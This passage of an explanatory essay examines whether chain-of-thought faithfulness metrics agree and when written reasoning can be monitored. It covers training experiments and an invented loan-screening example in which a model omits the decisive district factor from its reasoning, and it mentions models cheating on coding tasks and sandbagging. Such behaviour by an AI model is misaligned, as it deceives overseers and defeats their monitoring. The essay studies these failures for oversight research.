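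Leaving a hint out of the written reasoning doesn't show that the model concealed it. The hint may influence which facts the model recalls without the model representing that influence in a form it could report. A reader commenting on the blog post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers another possible explanation, that the examples used in instruction tuning may teach models to leave some information out. These explanations call for different remedies, and a count of missing hints doesn't show which one is correct.

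### Does training for one score improve the others?

If the metrics all measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, on OpenBookQA and LogiQA. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one metric, and picked the best and the worst. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst, and scored the trained model with all the metrics: truncation, filler tokens, inserted mistakes, paraphrasing, CC-SHAP and unlearning.

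| Metric used in training | Metric used in testing | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four text edits | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Text edits and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
| One of the four text edits | Another text edit | 96 of 144 |

Training on one text edit improved the score on another only two-thirds of the time, not much more than the half expected if gains and losses were equally likely. The clearest conflict was that training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because the inserted-mistakes metric rewards a model for changing its answer when the text changes, while the paraphrasing metric rewards it for keeping the answer.

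Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target, since its gains carry over more consistently. The counts barely support this, since 40 of 48 is 83% and 47 of 55 is 85%. The second figure also leaves out one configuration with five cases, in which Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate chains on LogiQA. The sizes of the gains support the conclusion better. On LogiQA, training on filler tokens improved the unlearning score by 79% as much as training on unlearning directly, but training on truncation improved it by only 23% as much. Averaged over both datasets, training on unlearning produced 83% of the truncation gain from training on truncation directly, and 86% of the filler-token gain from training on filler tokens directly.

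These gains were all small, averaging 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training across all metrics, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. They are also relative to the untrained model, so some of the shared improvement may come from training on the model's own chains rather than from the chosen metric. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by 6 to 8 points on average, which suggests that the training changed more than faithfulness. Training on pairs chosen at random would show how much of the transfer remains without selection by a metric.

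The scores rose much further when the researchers merged two trained models by adding up their weight changes. One merged version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.38 on both truncation and filler tokens, up from 0.12 and 0.15 before training. Its paraphrasing score, which should ideally be zero, went from −0.02 to −0.04.

An example shows what the first kind of training can reward. When asked for a good way to improve health, Qwen2.5-7B originally chose a spa trip but wrote that relaxation might not improve health in general. After training, it cited the supplied fact that rest is good for health, so its chain supported the choice. The new chain is more useful, and the model may well rely on it more, but that doesn't mean it is a truer account of why the model picked the spa trip. Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its results depend so much on the classifier, so their experiment can't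 show whether a model that relies more on its chain also reports more of what influenced its answer.

### What can an overseer rely on when the chain is necessary?

The columns of the four-case table may matter less for oversight if the task is hard enough. A model that can't reach the answer without writing can't simply decide first and invent a justification afterwards. Emmons and colleagues used a similar argument to support monitoring in 2025. In Bürger and colleagues' summary, monitoring fails when the chain rationalises an answer the model has already computed, but a chain that the model needs to reach its answer can be monitored.

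Bürger and colleagues report failures that this explanation doesn't cover. In their experiments, the model demonstrably needed the chain to reach the answer, so it could not have worked the answer out beforehand, yet a monitor could still miss the property it was meant to detect. They therefore distinguish whether the chain is necessary to reach the answer from whether it is necessary to process that property.

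A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out a factor that decided the answer. In an invented example, a model screens loan applications and has to write out several calculations to find an applicant's debt as a share of income. For one applicant the result is 38%, which is under the model's normal limit of 40%. But the applicant is from a district for which the model writes "the limit is 36%", so it refuses the loan. The answer depends on the calculations, because the model can't find the 38% without them, and on the sentence about the limit. But the written reasoning never mentions the district, which the model can recognise without writing anything down.

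Because the calculation has to pass through the chain, an overseer can prevent the model from reaching a reliable decision by stopping it partway or removing the text. A monitor can also check the arithmetic and compare the stated limit with the bank's rules. Without the rules, a monitor couldn't check the limit by reading a single chain more carefully. It would have to compare many applications, or change the district in one application and see whether the limit changes too.

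The guarantee is stronger when the harmful part of a task is also the difficult part. Korbak and colleagues' argument about long series of steps implies that a model can't work out a complicated plan to deceive someone entirely in its internal states. Even then, the monitor has to be able to understand what the model writes.

Bürger and colleagues cite work in which monitors reliably caught frontier models cheating on coding tasks, and other work in which monitoring had mixed results for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The difference may arise because finding a way to cheat on a coding task takes several steps, while deciding to give a wrong answer may take none. Researchers can test whether a particular behaviour needs written reasoning by forcing an answer without a chain. If the loan model can then give the limit it would apply to each district, the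 chain isn't necessary for that choice, however much the final decision depends on the chain.
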